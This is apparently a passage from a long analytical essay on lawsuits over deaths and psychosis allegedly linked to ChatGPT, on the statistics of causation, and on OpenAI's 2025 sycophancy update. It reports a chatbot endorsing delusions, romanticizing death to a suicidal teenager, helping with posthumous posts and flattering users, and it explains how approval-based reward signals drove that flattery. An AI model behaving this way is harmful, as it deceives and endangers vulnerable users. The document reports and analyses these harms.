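Some of this evidence has been public from the start, because Soelberg posted conversations with ChatGPT on social media. They make it hard to dispute that the chatbot endorsed his delusions, but how much difference the endorsement made is far more open to dispute. People who are becoming paranoid find confirmation in passing cars and their neighbors' behavior, and Lyons herself described a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe". Unlike a passing car, though, a chatbot answers and can supply details that the person had not thought of.

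OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the state case covered the same ground. He refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning. Whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a separate question from whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide, and OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks may also differ. A jury could therefore hold the company responsible for one death and not the other. Seeborg made no finding about the allegations.

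### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith, which did not worry his father, Charbel. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the family's allegations. The conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas without prompting, and produced dark statements that kept him engaged. In late March he told it about suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticized death. On 22 April he told it he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after he died, and it helped.

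Mathias's father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He also counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. Both words are ordinary in a discussion of Greek ethics, so a reader who saw one of those exchanges in isolation might have taken it for a decent tutorial, which is partly why this sort of harm is hard to detect.

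The case for causation is stronger here than in the Raine suit in one respect. The family's lawyers describe a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, and they report that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law (2026)). If that is right, OpenAI can't point to years of earlier risk. But teenagers often hide distress from their families, and the lack of another visible cause doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. The lawyers filed the suit on 14 October 2026, so little of the evidence has been tested.

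Mathias died about six months after OpenAI announced that it had improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, so his case is not just a complaint about a model the company has since fixed.

### Thirty-three lawsuits before one judge

The Habib suit is one of 33 that Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing in San Francisco as of 1 December 2026. The proceeding began with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order filed on 3 February. It initially covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew before it launched GPT-4o, but each family still has to prove its own facts.

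Some of the first cases were among seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven people had died by suicide.

The number of lawsuits is a bad guide to the number of deaths, because many plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in the same week as the Habib family, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. Their lawyers say both are recovering. Another plaintiff, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

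One event can also lead to several suits. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 filed seven suits in federal court. They allege that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the shooter's conversations even though her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument will be harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because her account had been flagged.

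On the other side of the ledger, most bereaved families never sue. Many will never read the chats, and some would not want to.

At least one alleged harm involves bad medical advice rather than despair or delusion. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Fixing sycophancy might do nothing to prevent this kind of failure.

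OpenAI has asked people to wait, writing in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that these cases involve many circumstances that initial filings often leave out. This is generally true of complaints, and equally true of a company's answer to them. The remedy for both is to see the chat logs.

### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

Liability for harm from a chatbot depends largely on whether the law treats it as a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, while the maker of a service is usually liable only if the plaintiff proves negligence. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

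Precedent partly supports OpenAI. Courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The families can cite the Florida ruling in Garcia's case, but it does not bind a California judge.

They would also have to apply its distinction between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check, if it is a defect, is a defect in the app, while a chatbot's opinion of the Stoics looks like an idea. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it resembles a design defect in resulting from how engineers trained the model, but it appears only in the words the model produces. The families' lawyers argue that OpenAI made a design choice when it put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI may reply that the families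 are suing over speech.

Judge Schulman had not settled the question as of 1 December 2026. If the families win on it, they will still have to prove causation, because strict liability removes only the need to show carelessness. A win for OpenAI on this point would not be evidence that ChatGPT is harmless, since a service can also kill someone.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the eight October complaints, which the same outside lawyers worked on.

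The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging paranoia, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

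A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death. That makes these suits easier to win than the families' suits in one respect, but also weaker evidence of how many people died. The eight complaints share text, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight. Their value as evidence will depend on the internal documents the states obtain.

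### What OpenAI's user data measure

The lawsuits cover a few dozen people out of hundreds of millions of users. For the rest, the best source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimates what percentage of users show certain signs of distress in a given week. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI reported more than 900 million in February 2026, and the last column below assumes the percentages had not changed.

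| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | People, of 800 million | People, of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the message column uses a looser test than the user column because it includes implicit signs. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages a day.

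OpenAI warned that its detection produces false positives, and for rare conditions these can easily outnumber the real cases. OpenAI gave no error rate, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, and a detector correctly flags 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, that is 999 people, more than half of the 1,799 flagged. The detector also misses 200 people who are in danger, and no detector can identify someone who tells the chatbot nothing.

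The more serious limit is that the data show distress among users but not its cause. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, and for each adult who dies there may be more than 20 others who attempt it. That makes at least 14 million attempts a year, or roughly 280,000 a week. If ChatGPT's users are typical and make up a tenth of humanity, about 28,000 of them attempt suicide in an average week. Far more people think about suicide than attempt it, so finding 1.2 million users with signs of planning or intent would be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

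Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different because it cannot exist without ChatGPT, but it is not in itself an injury. OpenAI is concerned about people who show signs of putting the model ahead of their relationships, obligations or well-being, and the weekly figure does not measure how many of them come to harm.

Whether a reply was bad is also partly a matter of judgment. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

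### Altman's figure of 1,500 a week

The best-known number in this debate is an estimate Altman gave in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and reasoned that if 10% of those people were ChatGPT users, about 1,500 a week may have talked to it and still killed themselves. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "We probably didn't save their lives."

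The estimate is simple to rebuild. WHO puts suicides in 2021 at 727,000, which is about 14,000 a week. Multiplying by ChatGPT's share of the world's 8.2 billion people gives the expected number of users who die by suicide:

14,000 × (weekly users ÷ 8.2 billion).

The estimate is about 1,200 with the 700 million weekly users of July 2025, about 1,500 with 900 million, and about 1,700 with a billion. Altman's round numbers therefore fit February 2026, when there were 900 million users, fairly well.

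This calculation counts ChatGPT users who die, not deaths that ChatGPT causes. It uses no information about what the chatbot does, so the result would be the same for any product with as many users, such as a weather app. The result also rises when more people sign up, even if the chatbot is unchanged.

The estimate is also only a rough count of users who die by suicide. It applies the general suicide rate to them, although 73% of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries and ChatGPT's users may be distributed quite differently. It includes users who never mentioned suicide to the chatbot, and there are presumably many of them. The WHO has good death registration data for only 86 of the 183 countries it covers.

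The figure is still useful for showing how much a small effect would matter. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 15 of those 1,500 weekly deaths would be due to it, or nearly 800 a year. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many. Either change would be around 0.1% of the world's suicides, far too small to detect in national statistics. The known facts are therefore compatible with ChatGPT either causing or preventing hundreds of suicides a year.

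### What would establish causation

Saying that a chatbot caused a death means that the person would have lived if the conversations had gone differently or had not happened. Nobody can observe that alternative, so courts ask what is more likely than not. A California jury typically asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. It does not have to be the only factor, so OpenAI's evidence about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant but does not by itself rule out the chatbot as a cause.

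Statistics can sometimes help with a single case. Suppose that a product multiplies the risk of death by R. For every 100 people who would have died anyway, 100R now die, and 100(R − 1) of those deaths are extra. The chance that any given death among users is one of the extra ones is therefore

(R − 1) / R.

The chance that a chatbot caused a particular death is more than one half only when the relative risk, R, is greater than 2. If chatbots raise the average risk by 1%, that chance is about 1%, and no family could win on statistics alone. But the same average could come from a tiny effect on everyone or a very large effect on a few people whose chat logs look like Soelberg's. Lawyers for those few would need the logs, the medical records, and testimony about how and when the person changed.

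Measuring the average effect requires comparing similar groups of people. Comparing heavy users with light users won't work, because people who are already in distress may use chatbots more for company. The standard solution is to assign people to groups at random. But suicide is rare, at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, so a trial would need about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in that rate.

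No university can run such a trial, and no ethics board would approve one designed to see whether people die. OpenAI, however, has the users and regularly changes the model they talk to. When it gives an update to some people before others, it creates comparison groups. With privacy safeguards, researchers could in principle match those groups to death records. Comparing how often users in each group show signs of suicidal planning would be far easier. About 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week, so 1.1 million users in each group would be enough to detect a 10% change in that rate within a week.

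The easier measure, a count of messages that show signs of distress, can't by itself establish how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* raised that question when OpenAI's figures came out. The count would rise if a chatbot was good at getting people to talk about their troubles, even if talking helped them, and it would fall if people in trouble stopped confiding in a cold one.

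A population estimate also gives only the net effect. If ChatGPT contributed to 15 deaths a week and prevented 15 others, even a perfect estimate would be zero.

### What psychiatrists and experimenters have found

The most informative evidence on delusions comes from individual patients. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The psychiatrists read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged the belief. This is better evidence than a legal complaint because the clinicians examined both the patient and the logs and were not seeking damages. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, each of which can bring on psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic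 medication, then relapsed three months later after stopping the medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots intensively. Both episodes therefore had possible causes other than the chatbot.

Dependence and loneliness are common enough to study in experiments. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This evidence is weaker than the randomized comparisons because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it didn't test whether they would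 have been better off without one.

A third kind of study tests chatbots without involving users. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude questions about suicide and concluded that all three needed "further refinement", according to Fortune (2025). Such tests are useful to engineers because anyone can repeat them after an update. However, they measure how well a chatbot answers a researcher's questions, and it may respond quite differently to someone in despair who has been talking to it for many evenings.

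There is also evidence of benefit, some of it from better-designed studies than the evidence of harm. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot that specialists had built for therapy. The others went on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved considerably more in the Therabot group. However, the result is a poor guide to what a general assistant does unsupervised, because Therabot was designed for therapy and staff watched its conversations for signs of danger. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, since people on it know they are getting nothing.

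There is little evidence beyond testimony that chatbots have saved lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and about 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen Replika and kept using it, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. Still, it would be inconsistent to take a bereaved father's account seriously and dismiss these students' reports. If even a small fraction of those reports are right, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may well have prevented some deaths.

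The evidence shows that people have been gravely harmed, and some have died, after long conversations in which a chatbot endorsed their delusions or responded badly when they were in crisis. Some of those who died would probably have lived otherwise, though no court had established this for any of the four suicides described above that led to lawsuits. No one knows how many deaths chatbots have caused or how many they have prevented.

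## Whether the deaths refute the premise

The learning-while-weak argument assumes that present failures are tolerable, which its defenders support by saying that the stakes are low. The deaths refute that claim if "low stakes" refers to harm to individuals, but not if it refers to catastrophe. They have almost no bearing on the claim in its comparative sense.

### One verdict for each sense

In the individual sense, the claim covers every failure and every user, so one counterexample refutes it. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) told the Senate that ChatGPT had offered to write his son's suicide note. Such an offer to a suicidal 16-year-old is likely to lead to serious harm, however rare these offers are.

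A small chance of death does not make the stakes low for a user, because stakes are what a person could lose, however unlikely the loss. Someone who bets a house on a horse that almost never loses is still playing for high stakes. A defender might object that, at the invented rate of two deaths a week among 900 million weekly users, the chance for any given user is about one in 450 million per week, but that figure measures only the odds.

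A single case in which the chatbot made the difference would refute the premise, though no court had found one. Suppose there is only a 40% chance, for each of the four suicides described earlier, that the chatbot helped to cause it. If the cases are independent, the chance that a chatbot helped to cause at least one is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. The cases aren't fully independent, because any general reason to doubt that chatbots can have this effect would weaken all of them. On the other hand, there are many more cases than four, and serious harm short of death, such as psychosis, counts too.

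The same evidence refutes the claim that nothing irreversible can happen yet. But that claim is a careless paraphrase of Altman, so refuting it doesn't refute what he said.

Dozens of separate deaths are compatible with the catastrophic claim, which is about damage to a whole society or to humanity. They are hardly evidence against it, because evidence counts against a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false. A chatbot that validates people in despair is about as likely to exist whether or not AI could help start a pandemic.

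The deaths may still be a reason to trust OpenAI's assurances about catastrophe less. If the families are right, the company either missed a dangerous fault in its main product or knew about the fault and released the product anyway. But this is weaker evidence than a direct test of what the models can do.

Deaths today can't refute the comparative claim either. Only evidence that later systems will be less dangerous could.

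### Why "lower than later" is not enough

The comparative claim is hard to refute because it rules out so little. Any harm is low relative to a greater one. On the TED stage, Altman described AI progress as an exponential curve along which the stakes increase, and on such a curve each year's stakes are low relative to the next year's. Suppose the worst possible failure would kill 10 people this year, and that this number grows tenfold every year. In the sixth year the worst failure would kill a million people, but the stakes would still be relatively low, because in the seventh it would kill 10 million. A developer who relied only on the comparative sense would therefore never reach a year when the stakes were too high to continue.

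What a defender of release needs is a comparison between the harm done now and the harm that the lesson prevents. Let h be the expected harm from releasing a model now, and H the harm from a serious failure later. Let p be the amount by which releasing now lowers the chance of that later failure, compared with the next best way of learning. Then, counting only totals and ignoring who bears the cost, release is worthwhile as a way of learning if

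pH > h.

The comparative claim is only that H > h. If H is a thousand times h, p has to be more than 0.1% to justify the release, which may well be true. But if people could have learned the same lesson from a staged release or a laboratory study, p is zero and the size of H makes no difference. The comparative claim is therefore useful to a defender who already has an argument that release teaches something, that the lesson carries over to stronger AI, and that nobody could have learned it with less harm.

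### What Altman was answering on stage

Altman's words can be read in more than one way, so it matters what he and Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had been discussing. The Singju Post's transcript gives good support for the reading that he meant catastrophe.

Anderson asked Altman for the scariest thing he had seen inside OpenAI. Altman said the company was not hiding a conscious or self-improving model. He then divided people's worries about AI into two groups. The "big risks" were that people would misuse very powerful models, for example for bioterror or cyberattacks, and that self-improving models would lead to some loss of control. The second group was everything else, such as disinformation or models saying things people don't like, which he thought was what many people really meant by AI risk. A chatbot that draws a teenager towards suicide doesn't fit well in either group, because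 it isn't a weapon and the harm is more than someone disliking what it said.

Anderson stayed with the big risks and then asked why members of the safety team had left. Altman replied that there were different views about AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record. He said that about 10% of the world used its systems a lot and that the company was very proud of its safety record. Anderson objected that a track record wasn't really the issue when people fear that "we may wake up one day and the world is ending". He cared about whether OpenAI was prepared to shut things down quickly.

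Altman agreed that this was important. He said that a company can't wait until its model is really smart to start caring about safety, and that the stakes increase along the curve. He then made the remark about learning from deployment while the stakes are relatively low. In that context, the remark is a claim about catastrophe, that this year's model is less likely to end the world than a later one and so now is the time to learn.

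A later exchange supports the same conclusion. Anderson asked whether Altman would press a button that would probably give his son an unbelievable life but had a 10% chance of destroying him. Altman said no, and that he didn't feel he was doing anything like that with his work. He then spoke of the risk from his work as a risk to the world, saying he had really cared about not destroying it even before he had a child.

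### The case for a more personal reading

Other parts of the conversation, such as Altman's pride in OpenAI's track record, are harder to reconcile with a purely catastrophic reading. No company has ever ended the world, so not having done so isn't much of a record. If his pride meant anything, it was about how the product affects the people who use it. He returned to the subject after Anderson had dismissed it, insisting that "the track record does matter" and citing a company that rushed out products with real safety issues as an example of a bad one.

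The word "stakes" came up again within minutes, when Anderson asked about agents, AI systems that act on a person's behalf by clicking around the internet and using their accounts. Altman said that when a system with that access makes a mistake, "it's much higher stakes", and that people won't use an agent unless they trust it not to empty their bank account or delete their data. Those are losses to one customer. If agents raise the stakes in this sense, Altman was ranking a drained bank account well above any harm a chatbot could do by talking to someone, which is wrong if a conversation can contribute to a death.

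The audience had some reason to think that the stakes under discussion included those for individuals as well as for humanity. Earlier in the interview, Altman had promoted a new memory feature and described a ChatGPT that gets to know a person over their life and becomes a "companion".

Altman had also used the phrase before, about embarrassing faults in a product. In March 2023, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI wanted to "make our mistakes while the stakes are low", without the word "relatively". They were discussing political bias, and Fridman had just described a test in which ChatGPT wrote more praise of Joe Biden than of Donald Trump. Altman said such faults had become much less common in GPT-4.

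OpenAI's documents allow both readings. In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI wrote that the stakes rise as AI becomes more powerful, which is the comparative sense. It also included risks to a single person among those it had to manage, alongside the irrecoverable loss of human thriving. One of its examples of misaligned AI is a system that influences people to take actions they otherwise wouldn't, which is close to what the families allege. Yet four days after the TED talk, OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion.

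Altman most likely meant to compare present and future risks of catastrophe, and assumed that failures in ordinary conversation were mild. The deaths refute that assumption but not his comparison.

### How generously to read him

Philosophers apply the principle of charity to ambiguous arguments. A guide from Lander University describes it as understanding a point of view in its clearest and most credible form before judging it. This is partly a matter of fairness, but it is also practical. If a critic refutes only the claim that the stakes are low for individuals, others can reply that Altman was talking about catastrophe, and the critic has to start again.

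But it isn't obvious which reading of an argument is the strongest. Lewiński points out in *The Paradox of Charity* that the reading that makes a premise easiest to defend can leave the argument weak. Suppose someone says, "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means a person who has lied at least once, the premise is almost certainly true but a poor reason to distrust anyone. If it means a habitual liar, the premise needs more evidence but gives a much better reason.

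"Low stakes" involves the same trade-off. The comparative sense is the easiest to defend and gives the least support to release. The individual sense would strongly support release, since it means that the product can't seriously hurt anyone, but it is false. The catastrophic sense was well supported in April 2025. It supports the conclusion that releasing a model won't cause a catastrophe, which is a good reason not to ban it as a threat to humanity but doesn't show that it is safe for a lonely teenager. Even on a charitable reading, none of the three senses is both true and sufficient to justify release to the general public. The argument seems stronger than it is when someone defends the premise in the comparative or catastrophic sense and then draws a conclusion that needs the individual one.

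An analyst who gives one party the benefit of the doubt takes it away from the other, which Lewiński calls the paradox of charity. If we read Altman as talking only about the end of the world, Raine seems to have quoted him out of context. If we side with Raine, Altman told the public that it could tolerate his product's mistakes.

Lewiński's solution is to make the benefit of the doubt depend on the setting. A teacher should usually give it to students, but a judge shouldn't give it to the prosecution, nor a peer reviewer to the paper under review. He quotes the logician Ralph Johnson, who put the limit more bluntly, "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" Lewiński is particularly wary of vague claims in politics and commerce, because the speaker can convey a strong message and then, when criticized, retreat to a weaker one that the words also allow.

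American consumer law follows a similar principle. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (1983), when a seller's claim has more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, "the seller is liable for the misleading interpretation". The seller isn't liable for outlandish readings. An advertiser may sell Danish pastry made in America, for example, even if a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But it isn't outlandish to think that "stakes" include what happens to users, since Altman used the word that way himself a few minutes later.

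The FTC normally presumes that claims about safety matter to consumers, and it asks whether people would have chosen differently if they hadn't been misled. Raine (2025) told senators in written answers, *Questions for the Record*, that with any warning the family would never have let Adam use ChatGPT. Altman's remark at TED can't have influenced that choice, because he spoke on the day Adam died, but other parents were making the same choice afterwards.

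This is only an analogy, since it would be a stretch to treat a conference interview as an advertisement. The FTC also judges a claim in its whole context, which helps Altman, because his remark answered a question about the world ending. Still, the principle is sensible. A reader judging whether the learning-while-weak argument is any good should read it charitably, as a claim about catastrophe, but should go by the ordinary meaning of a company's words when judging what it has led its customers to believe.

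### What Raine was asking

Raine put "low stakes for who?" to the committee and to Altman as a demand for an account, not as a refutation. As a refutation it would be weak, because it works only against a sense of "low stakes" that Altman probably didn't intend. Raine quoted the word "relatively" along with the rest of the phrase, and followed the question with a demand that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o. In written answers a month later, he asked Congress to have Altman testify about what the company knew and when, and whether Altman believed GPT-4o was safe.

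Read this way, the question is a good one, because nobody can judge whether the stakes are low without knowing who bears the risk. Altman would be wrong to answer that they are low for each user, and if he answers that they are low for humanity, he concedes that the phrase never covered Raine's son.

Altman could also answer that the stakes are low for society as a whole, with the users counted in the total. This is his best reply, and it fits his later talk of "bounded risks", but it requires him to have a total. Raine used a total too when he told the senators that Altman's estimate of 1,500 suicides a week among ChatGPT users showed that Altman knew "exactly what the stakes are". The estimate doesn't show that, because it counts users who die by suicide, not deaths that ChatGPT causes. But an estimate of the deaths it causes would be a proper answer to Raine's question, and OpenAI is in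 a much better position to produce one than Raine is.

### What could count against the surviving premise?

If the premise concerns only catastrophe, and separate deaths never amount to one, it can seem that nothing that happens to users could count against it. The philosopher Antony Flew raised this kind of objection to religious claims in *Theology & Falsification* (1950). Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle, and one insists that a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but detect nobody. The believer decides that the gardener must be invisible, intangible and without scent. The skeptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

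Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". To assert something is to deny something else, so a claim compatible with every possible event asserts nothing. He asked what such assurances are "really a guarantee against". Defenders of the premise could easily qualify it in the same way. If a boy died, they could say that the stakes are low for society, and if a hundred people died, they could say that these were a hundred separate incidents.

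Basil Mitchell replied in Flew, Hare and Mitchell's *Theology & Falsification* (1971) that a fact can count against a belief without refuting it. He imagined a resistance fighter in an occupied country who meets a stranger and comes to trust him completely. Later the fighter sees the stranger in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. He still believes the stranger is on his side, but he admits that what he saw counts against this belief. If he dismissed it, people would think him thoughtless or insane.

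A defender of release can say something similar about the deaths, and the claim is then no longer empty. But Mitchell was describing faith, and his fighter refuses to test the stranger. Mitchell distinguished faith from a provisional hypothesis, which a person gives up if experience counts against it. A company's claim about its product's safety should be a provisional hypothesis, so the company should be able to say in advance what would make it give up the claim.

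Enough separate deaths would refute the premise. If a chatbot with a billion users killed one in 1,000 of them every year, always one at a time, it would cause a million deaths a year, more than all the world's suicides. Nobody would call the stakes for society low. The limit therefore lies somewhere between dozens of deaths and a million, but the premise doesn't specify where. Unless someone sets the limit beforehand, the premise's defenders can keep raising it as the deaths mount.

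The simplest limit is a total number of deaths. Altman accepted the reasoning behind such a limit when Fridman suggested that people were arguing about small stuff, replying that "the small stuff is the big stuff in aggregate". But the total has to cover a set period, because deaths at any steady rate will eventually pass any limit. A product with more users would also reach a fixed total sooner than an equally safe product with fewer. And since nobody can yet say how many deaths chatbots cause, a developer could promise to stop at 1,000 and never find out that it had reached that number.

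A rate per user avoids the first two problems but has others. If a product with 500 million users contributes to two deaths a week, then grows to a billion users and contributes to three, the rate falls by a quarter while the number of deaths rises by half. An average over all users can also hide a much higher risk to a small group. If two deaths a week both occur among the 1.35 million of 900 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the weekly risk in that group is about one in 675,000, or 667 times the average.

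A single mass event of the kind that *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a catastrophic risk would refute the catastrophic claim beyond dispute, but only after the catastrophe had happened. Tests of what models can do are better because they can provide evidence against the premise before anyone dies. In April 2025, OpenAI based its confidence partly on such tests, and it expected the results to change soon. Such tests are a good answer to Flew on weapons and cyberattacks, but they don't help with separate deaths, which a model can contribute to without dangerous expertise.

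For deaths spread across separate incidents, the best candidate for a test comes from the definition of the catastrophic sense, which concerns the damage a failure can do before someone corrects it. The premise fails for a flaw if it contributes to more deaths before someone corrects it than the limit society sets. With California's figure of 50 deaths as the limit, but without the requirement that they come from a single incident, a flaw that contributes to two deaths a week stays within the limit if the developer corrects it in less than 25 weeks. At 20 deaths a week, the developer has two and a half weeks.

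The limit of 50 is open to argument, but any limit would make the premise that present failures are tolerable depend on how quickly developers correct them. If a flaw goes uncorrected, even one death a year will eventually add up to more than any limit.

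## Whether the harms led to the promised lessons

Harm to people leads to safer products only if somebody notices the failure and works out its cause, and the developer then corrects it and remembers the lesson when the next model is ready to launch. OpenAI corrected one failure in five days, but others lasted for many months.

### The update of April 2025

Thirteen days after Altman's TED talk, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them excessively. The company published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on 2 May and describes the training.

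OpenAI trains each version on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update changed memory, used fresher data and added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

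A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a blunt answer to someone's bad business plan scores 3 on the main signal and 0 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 2 on both. On the main signal alone, training pushes the model towards the blunt answer. If engineers add the thumbs ratings at half weight, the answers tie at 3. At any greater weight, training favours the flattering answer, even if nobody asked for flattery.

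OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other people's. The users who got the update liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But the test was badly suited to catching the fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and the test measured their approval again.

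Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers. It relied on the numbers and later called that the wrong decision.

The accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate people and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before the public saw it.

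The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

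OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over bad behavior even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would announce even subtle changes and let volunteers try some updates early. These measures are sensible and follow from what went wrong.

### Noticing

OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because it annoyed people who could recognize it. Someone who asks about a cereal cafe as a joke knows the answer is silly, but a user who believes he has made a great mathematical discovery is more likely to press thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees. User complaints are therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy in the conversations where it does the most damage.

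Signs of the more serious problem had appeared a month earlier. In March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress or self-harm. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

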